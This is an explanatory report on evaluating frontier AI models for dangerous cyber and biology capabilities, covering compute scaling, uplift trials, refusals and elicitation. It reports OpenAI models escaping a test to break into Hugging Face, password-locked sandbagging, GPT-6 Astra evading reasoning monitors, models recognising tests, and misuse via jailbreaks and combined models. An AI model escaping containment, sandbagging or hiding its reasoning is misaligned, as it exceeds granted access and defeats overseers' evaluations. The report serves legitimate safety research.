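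In 2024, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, gave several versions of GPT-4 the same simple scaffold and 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, building a small website and answering hard questions. The version straight from pretraining completed about 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, completed about 30%. This gain was comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both had METR's best scaffold. Since both versions of GPT-4 came from the same pretraining, most of the improvement probably came from making stored knowledge usable. The true gap may be smaller, because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the version without post-training.

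METR then tried to improve the agent by adding better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it much more capable. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

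That conclusion is out of date in at least one respect. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, the limit for each attempt, but newer models can make use of far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on programming, mathematics, medicine and general academic knowledge, and added AISI's existing results in cybersecurity. The token limit was at least 5 million per attempt, and 100 million in one cybersecurity test. The scaffold was simple and used only general methods. It summarised earlier work when the record grew too long, and it let the models reconsider and resubmit their answers.

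More computing substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, hard mathematics and work at a computer terminal, and newer models usually gained more from it. Testers who give every model the same small computing budget may therefore miss more of each new model's ability. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Giving advice to somebody in a laboratory is probably more like answering those questions than like programming, so biology may not follow the same pattern as cybersecurity.

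Part of the improvement came from telling the models whether each answer was right, especially on the academic questions and one of the programming tests. A novice with a biology question can't give that feedback, just as they can't tell which of the hundred conflicting answers discussed earlier is right. But models also improved when they revised their answers without any hint of whether they were correct.

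AISI has estimated how a larger token budget affects the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models completed tasks of roughly two hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists the longest task in the same set as only 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is less certain. The increase came from the larger token budget alone, with no change to the models' weights.

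Researchers disagree about where the gains from more run-time computing stop. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that returns diminish and that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every generation of models, although that number rises over time. It estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the computing needs roughly 25 times as much at run time to make up for it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on long simulated attacks and found no levelling off. The two findings are compatible if long attacks need more tokens than anyone has yet used on them. AISI's other results suggest this, since the computing an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task.

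### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity abilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities. They said the abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing software.

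Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, was good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw. In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 flaws that it had found in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the test. Company engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to join separate pieces into a complete attack. This looks like the case of a model that had most of what a task needed and then acquired the rest.

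In the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a commentator doubts the company's explanation and suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) aimed at these skills. Outsiders can't easily check either account. If Anthropic is right, any developer that makes its models better at programming should expect similar abilities to appear, even if it doesn't want them. Developers have more choice if the abilities came from targeted training. Mythos Preview is also a new model and may know things about software that Opus 4.6 did not, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from better use of the same knowledge.

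Outside tests confirm much of the improvement, whatever caused it. AISI has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished.

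A month later, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The 32 steps aren't equally hard and independent, but if they were, a rise in reliability from about 96% to 98% per step would be enough to double the completion rate. Luck could also account for some of the difference, with only ten attempts per model. Still, the calculation shows how a modest update to a model, under the same name, could change which tasks it can complete from start to finish.

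The network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws was weaker. Companies using the model reported many more flaws than before, but they had also spent much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily examined piece of software that people had already checked with other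 AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The improvement seems to have come mainly in building exploits, where earlier models had been weakest.

### Hugging Face

In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, people told Mythos Preview to attack, but OpenAI's models escaped from their own test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to.

The case matters because the models gained access that their operators had not given them. Testers usually judge what a model could do from its knowledge and the tools it has, and an isolated environment is supposed to limit those tools. If a model is skilled enough to escape, it may gain others, so the tools it was given no longer reliably limit what it can do. The incident also makes AISI's caveat about its simulated network less reassuring, since this time the target was a real company. It doesn't show that well-defended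 targets in general would fall, or that there is a comparable risk in biology, where an escaped model would still need people and laboratories.

### Models used together

The added tool can also be another model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could produce harmful material at much higher rates with two models than with either alone, even when separate tests would have judged each model safe. Doing so did not require defeating the stronger model's safety training. In one set of tests, the best-known pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% by itself. The researchers used a third model to grade the results, which may have introduced errors, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference.

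Success generally rose as either model in the pair improved. A model that its developer tested correctly may therefore become more dangerous, even with its weights and tools unchanged, because another company has released a new model.

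## Does a model's knowledge help people do dangerous work in practice?

In biology, unlike cybersecurity, a person still has to do the physical work that a model describes. Whether the model makes that person more dangerous depends on their ability to get the right knowledge out of it, notice its mistakes, and carry out its advice. Researchers call the combined effect uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

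### How an uplift trial works

The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, such as people with no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use a model might differ from the rest in skill or enthusiasm. The control group needs the internet because much of what a novice can learn from a model is also in papers, textbooks and videos. If the control group had no resources, the measured benefit of the model would include information people could have found without it.

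Researchers should decide before a trial what counts as success. If they require a finished product, the trial measures something closer to real harm, but they learn little if hardly anyone finishes. Counting completed steps gives more data, but it is a less direct measure of harm because someone can complete most of the steps without producing a virus.

A common measure of the effect is the risk ratio:

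risk ratio = (share of the model group that succeeds) / (share of the control group that succeeds)

A ratio of 2 means that people with a model were twice as likely to succeed as people without one. In a small trial this number depends heavily on luck, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval around it. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. Roughly, the interval contains the ratios that fit the data. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect, but it is just as compatible with many other values in it, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't mean that there was no difference.

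### 153 novices in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on trials were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

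All 153 participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate models that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, on devices and a network that blocked AI tools. They could read discussion forums but not ask questions there. Four of them later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

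The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were the core steps: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling two specified pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

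Four of the 77 people (5.2%) with models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 (6.6%) without. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the models would have seemed to help.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were far too high, but both implied that models would make success a little more than twice as likely, and the interval doesn't exclude that. If models doubled the odds of completing the sequence, from 6.6% of people to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time.

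The results for separate tasks are a little more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, and the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. However, with this many comparisons, chance can easily produce one or two significant results. People's progress within tasks is more suggestive. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate for 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend that did not reach significance.

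Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which used results from the other tasks to improve the estimates for tasks with few successes. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind was about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that interval. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The analysis gave an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. It deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing the results, but it uses far more of the data.

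Together, the results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chances of success by more than about 2.6, but they are consistent with a doubling or with no help at all. Participants did separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, set up the equipment or combine the tasks into one project, so success in a real attempt would presumably be rarer. On the other hand, a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, and colleagues to ask. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

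### Novices at a computer

The same month, researchers at SecureBio, the AI data company Scale AI and elsewhere published a trial with a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"), with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were also from 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4.

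Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, switching between using models and using only the internet, so that each person's results could be compared under both conditions. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer coding task each, either with or without models. The problems came from eight test collections.

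Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures appear to be ratios of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, and from 5.1% to 27.7% on the virology troubleshooting test that o3 had done well on.

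On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts scored 31% on the pathogen test and 22.2% on the virology test. They did better than the novices in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the novices had also tested language models before, and probably used them better than most beginners would.

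Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. People had trouble recognising which answers to trust, even though 83% of them tried to check. The main exception was a set of very hard academic questions, on which people with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions online, so this exception may not be meaningful.

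On one long virology task, access to models made no clear difference. Participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the system in question, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the hard part, which was finding the right literature. That would fit the idea that models help novices partly by supplying knowledge they wouldn't know how to look for. But some models had refused to help with this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

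Nearly 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, though some may have met refusals and not mentioned them.

### Why the two trials disagree

The trials used overlapping sets of models, and both compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. Their results probably differ mainly because the trials set different tasks and scored them differently.

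An expert who writes a test question uses the correct technical language, includes the relevant details and makes sure that the question has an answer. Someone in a laboratory whose cells are dying has to work out what to ask without that help, and may leave out a crucial detail. Participants in Active Site's laboratory sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the participants never uploaded a picture. Those who used the models more did no better in cell culture than those who used them less.

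Laboratory success also depends on completing a chain of steps, and each added step lowers the chance of finishing. Help with one question can raise a test score, but the same help may make no visible difference in the laboratory if the person fails at the next step. Growing a batch of cells takes days, compared with an afternoon to answer a question, which leaves time for only a few attempts.

Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, such as how to handle samples without contaminating them and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory, with and without AI models, named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without grew more convinced that models would have helped.

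When the results came out, many people took them as evidence that tacit knowledge was the barrier. The molecular cloning records seemed to support this. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for the task, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, yet only 12 succeeded. It looked as if nearly everyone had learned from the models which materials to use, but most had then failed at the hands-on lab work.

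In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those used an unsuitable method to join them, leaving 29 who could have succeeded in the lab.

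| Where the 77 people with models ended up in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong DNA pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The largest group of failures came from a choice that people could make entirely at a computer, and that a model with the right information should have got right. Hong and colleagues also reported that models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Cloning was also the only one of the five tasks in which the model group had a lower success rate than the control group.

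Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice failed. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this group's 41% success rate as a possible maximum, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. Some people may have chosen wrongly because they misread or ignored correct advice. Even so, a lack of hands-on skill was clearly not the only barrier.

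### What better models might change

Better recall and reasoning reduce similar failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts better. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much more. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people (32% of the group) would have completed the cloning task instead of 12 (16%). This probably overestimates the effect of advice on that choice alone, because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly would have done just as well in the lab. But better models might also help with the lab work, for instance by recognising a problem in a photograph, and might encourage some of the 17 people who never got started.

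A doubling in one task wouldn't double the number of people who finish the whole sequence, because they must also grow the cells and produce the virus. But it would be a bigger effect than the trial measured.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Tests showing that a new model answers an old question correctly are useful, but they don't show whether a beginner would ask the question properly, believe the answer and carry it out.

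### People who already have the skills

A trained biologist tends to lack only specific details. They already know how to handle samples, can ask precise questions and will often notice a bad answer. They may gain less from basic explanations than a novice, but they can use much more of what a model gives them.

Early trials found that models gave people little help with dangerous work. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to plan biological threats on paper, and gave some of them access to GPT-4. Those with access scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

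Models helped more in Anthropic's later trials. The company's 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes expert trials with 33 participants, who wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. People with models received 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for people with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

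These trials include a 2026 model, which the laboratory trial of novices could not include. But they test written plans, and a plan that earns almost two-thirds of the marks may still contain a mistake that would make it fail. A developer also ran them on its own models. The tasks and marking differed from those in OpenAI's trial, so the apparent rise between 2024 and 2026 doesn't show how much models improved.

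Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached the company's capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both judgements can be true if the model mainly makes such a group faster or less prone to error at work it could already do. A well-resourced group has the laboratory, materials and trained staff that most novices lack, so the barriers that held back a novice with good advice would do much less to stop it.

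No laboratory trial seems to have tested how much a model helps trained biologists. This is a serious gap because a model could probably help them do dangerous work before it could help anyone else. Such a trial would be hard to run safely, and skilled volunteers would be harder to find than undergraduates. But they would succeed more often, so the result should depend less on luck.

### Are skill, materials and intent the real limits?

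People who think the danger is smaller than it looks have a reasonable case. The best trial so far found no significant improvement, although the experts who helped forecast it had expected a large one. More than half the people who made a workable choice in cloning still failed. The organisers also supplied everything an attacker would have to buy or steal without attracting attention, and paid the participants to take part. An AI model can explain where a procedure goes wrong, but it can't provide manual skill, regulated materials or a wish to kill people. If very few people want to cause a catastrophe and have the means to try, multiplying their chances of success by 1.4 may add little to the overall risk.

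The same trial also gives reasons to doubt that tacit skill is a firm barrier. Researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed it by using videos and trying repeatedly. Five of them completed the whole core sequence. People can evidently learn some of what is called tacit knowledge from public sources in eight weeks.

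A model with better recall and reasoning can give good advice more often, but that alone doesn't provide a laboratory or make someone want to kill. The trial can't settle how much protection the need for materials and intent gives, because it removed the need to obtain materials and didn't test intent.

People who worry more also argue that trials are always out of date. According to METR (2026), Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Some written biology tests cost a similar amount to develop, so time is the bigger problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. The analysis of their conversations appeared on 6 November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session. Three days later, Anthropic published a report on even newer models, Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 (SecureBio, *Longitudinal Tracking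 of BioTIER Performance*, 2026).

This argument justifies caution about treating the 2025 result as reassuring in 2026, but it can't show that the newer models are dangerous. If it could, no negative result would ever count, because a newer model will always exist by the time anyone publishes the result. The transcript analysis strengthens the argument because it identifies a specific weakness in the old models and reports that newer ones have largely overcome it.

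Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would test that prediction directly. By a rough calculation, the trial would need well over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 12%. A cheaper version could concentrate on cloning, where wrong advice most visibly set participants back, and give participants more practice in using the models. METR thinks teams can now run such trials faster with no loss of rigor, because they learned so much from the first one.

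## How do evaluators find out what a model could do?

Trials with volunteers take too long to repeat for every new model, so developers rely mostly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test the model itself. These evaluations try to estimate the most that a determined user could get from a model. Ordinary use is a poor guide because most people ask once and give up if the model declines. Someone planning an attack could reword the question a hundred times, give the model tools, pay for more computing, or train the model further if they have its weights.

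An evaluator can only report the best performance that they managed to produce. If several ways of getting a model to do a task give scores s₁, s₂ and so on, then

true ability ≥ max(s₁, s₂, …)

provided that the scores don't come from luck or cheating. A high score shows that the model can do the task. A low score may mean only that nobody has found the right method yet.

### What the tests measure

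The simplest tests are multiple-choice quizzes. A well-known one from 2024, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), covers biology, chemistry (about 400 questions) and computer security. It tests knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but not very dangerous in itself. Quizzes like this are easy to run and mark, and models rarely refuse to answer them. But picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and neither is the same as carrying out a task.

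Such quizzes became too easy for leading models some time ago. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that several matched or beat experts on WMDP's biology questions. Once most strong models score this well, the test is saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish between them. High scores also don't show that a model is dangerous. Many biology lecturers would do well on the same questions, but knowing the answers wouldn't enable them to build a weapon.

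The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is harder. It is the written troubleshooting test on which o3 did so well. Virologists wrote the questions, which are mainly about tacit knowledge and experiments that have gone wrong. The test leaves out openly hazardous material. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

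That rule makes guessing almost useless, but it also exaggerates differences in knowledge. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, their chance of getting the whole question right is q⁶. Experts score 21.1% on the text-only questions, which corresponds to judging about 77% of single statements correctly. A model that scores 52% judges about 90% correctly. The model is clearly better, but its score, about two and a half times the experts', overstates how much more virology it knows.

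In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 before its release. It scored 52.0% on the full VCT, including the questions with images, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have reached similar levels. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 such models on four of SecureBio's tests. The table compares the best of them with GPT-5.5.

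| Test | What it covers | Human expert reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting | 21.1% (text only) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, text only) | 52.0% (with images) |
| Human pathogens | Work with viruses of special concern | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, in free-form answers | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

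The two groups of results come from different evaluators and, for some tests, different sets of questions, so small gaps between them mean little. The comparison with experts is also rough, though on at least two of the tests it favored the experts, because they answered questions matched to their own fields. Even the weakest of the 13 open-weight models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test.

Despite these scores, beginners had little success with the models. Reflection AI asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the study was too small to establish that, especially without a comparison group that had only the internet.

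A low quiz score is also inconclusive if the model was tested without tools, because a real user could give it a browser to look up information it lacks.

Evaluators therefore also test agents with tools. SecureBio's ABC-Bench sets biosecurity tasks for them. In one task, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts (82.1%) and solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. In a harder task, it averaged 27.9% across attempts and 51.6% when only its best attempt at each problem was counted. The higher figure matters more if the user could tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Such tests are closer to real work than a quiz is, but each of these tasks had only ten problems, and neither involved a laboratory.

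In cybersecurity, an agent test can be very close to the real task. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on two tests of turning known software flaws into working exploits, without the safeguards it uses in the public product. Astra scored 42.4% on the harder test, ExploitGym, and 100% on ExploitBench, where its predecessor scored 78.5%. The perfect score is only a minimum estimate of Astra's ability, because ExploitBench can't measure how much more the model could do.

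### Testing with and without safeguards

When a model refuses to answer a test question, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have answered. Claude Opus 4, for instance, refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would make the model look ignorant. Excluding them gives it a high score, but that score is based on fewer than a tenth of the questions, perhaps the easiest ones.

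A model can refuse a request and still give useful information. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help, then supplied part of the solution while suggesting a safer alternative. In one task, it included a refusal in every run and still earned marks. Repeated refusals also made it hard for SecureBio's specialists to establish how much the model knew in two of their fields, though they spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of it. OpenAI's separate filter for biological content was off at the time, but the model's refusal training was still in place.

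Evaluators would rather test what developers call a "helpful-only" model, a version that has had no refusal training or that the developer has retrained to stop refusing. Its results matter because people may be able to get around a model's refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to do this. A user may find a prompt that defeats the refusals (a jailbreak), or use a service that lets customers train the model further. Someone could also steal the weights.

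Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish results for both versions, because the helpful-only version shows roughly how bad things could get if the safeguards failed, and the finished version shows how well the safeguards work. Together, the results suggest what a developer should do next.

| | Finished model reliably refuses | Finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version shows no dangerous ability | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe for now, but refusals need work before a more capable model arrives |
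| Helpful-only version shows dangerous ability | May be safe as a controlled service, if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

A developer could easily overlook the top right-hand case, because weak refusals seem not to matter when a model can't do anything dangerous. Nobody fixes them, and when the developer then adds a capability, they are the only protection left.

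Bowen and colleagues tried the method on four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability from WMDP's chemistry quiz, which the finished models would answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the quiz questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied. The results are in their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025).

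| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry quiz | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was at least three times as likely to comply. Anyone who looked only at the knowledge scores would have treated the two models alike. If the highest acceptable quiz score were 60%, OpenAI would have needed to strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before releasing it, while o1 might have been acceptable as a controlled service. If the limit were 80%, all four models would pass, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about its successors.

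The researchers made up these limits for the example, and their conclusions depend heavily on them. They say that at the 60% limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro may be safe even as open-weight models. A chemistry quiz can't support that conclusion, for the reasons that apply to any low score from a model tested without tools. The case study is useful for showing that a model's ability to do a task can differ from its compliance with requests to do it, and Bowen and colleagues claim little more for it.

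One objection to Bowen and colleagues' proposal is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the helpful-only version can't do the dangerous task, measuring refusals seems unnecessary, and if the finished model refuses reliably, its underlying ability may not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people plan. A developer who has measured only ability or only refusals doesn't know what to expect when the model improves or a safeguard fails. Another objection is that a helpful-only model is itself hazardous, and a developer may have to build one just for the test. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strictly limiting who can use it.

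A survey of developers' reports in early 2025 found that only OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results for both versions. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often they still refused, and Google had reported only on its finished model. Meta summed up its weapons tests in a single sentence. Reporting has improved unevenly since then. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary from late 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro named many tests without giving the results, and he finds some of the same problem in Anthropic's 150-page report.

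### How evaluators bring out a model's best performance

Removing refusals is only the start of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best possible performance. The evaluator next makes sure that the model understands the task and can submit an answer, because small faults here can lower scores a lot. The instructions in Reflection AI's test software were to reply with "ANSWER:" followed by a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software then counted clear answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed and corrected this for every model; otherwise, the scores would have understated how much biology some of them knew.

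The evaluator then tries different instructions, adds worked examples, and supplies the tools that a capable attacker would have. The model may also need help using these tools. SecureBio judged GPT-5.5's biological reasoning strong but saw it lose marks for simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in code. A better scaffold might catch such mistakes.

Next, evaluators can give the model repeated attempts and more computing. AISI's cybersecurity results, described earlier, show how much more computing can help. A tight limit can hide a model's ability, and so can the way evaluators score attempts that reach the limit. Beam's score of 82.1% excludes two of 30 attempts because they ran out of time. Counting those two as failures would lower the score to 76.7%, while excluding them and the one refusal would raise it to 85.2%. All three scores are correct, but they measure slightly different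 things.

The last step is to train the model further on the task or a similar one. This can do more than prompting because it changes the weights, and a few hundred examples may be enough to make stored knowledge usable.

This procedure has no defined stopping point. If each new method still raises the score, the model can probably do better, but a score that has levelled off may only mean that the evaluator has run out of ideas. To judge a low score, readers need to know which methods the evaluator tried, but developers often don't report them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared recent reports with a proposed reporting standard and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the least developed items in all of them.

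### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also do badly on an evaluation on purpose rather than by accident, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether further training could recover abilities hidden in this way. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that ability further training recovered without it.

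A few good worked examples were often enough to recover a hidden skill fully. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, including skills locked behind a different password. When the researchers had no good examples, they could only reward the model for its own successful attempts. This was less reliable but still often worked. It requires the model to succeed sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

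The result was reassuring for tasks that people can do, because they can write the examples, but less so for tasks at which the model is better than any human expert. In biology, nobody should want to write a set of expert solutions to a weapons problem. The researchers had also used a simple kind of training to hide the abilities, and a model that had come to hide an ability in some other way might be harder to unlock.

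Newer models can also hide sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. Developers often watch for it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra could sandbag successfully if it tried, but not that it did so in its biology or cybersecurity tests. Still, they make honest-looking reasoning somewhat weaker evidence that a model is not sandbagging.

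A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that this had become more common by the end of 2025. Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Opus 4.6 that is associated with being tested, and found that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may behave better when it suspects a test. Alternatively, checking for a test may be part of how it detects suspicious requests, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. These were tests of behaviour, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 conceals any ability, though a model that did conceal abilities would find it useful to recognise tests.

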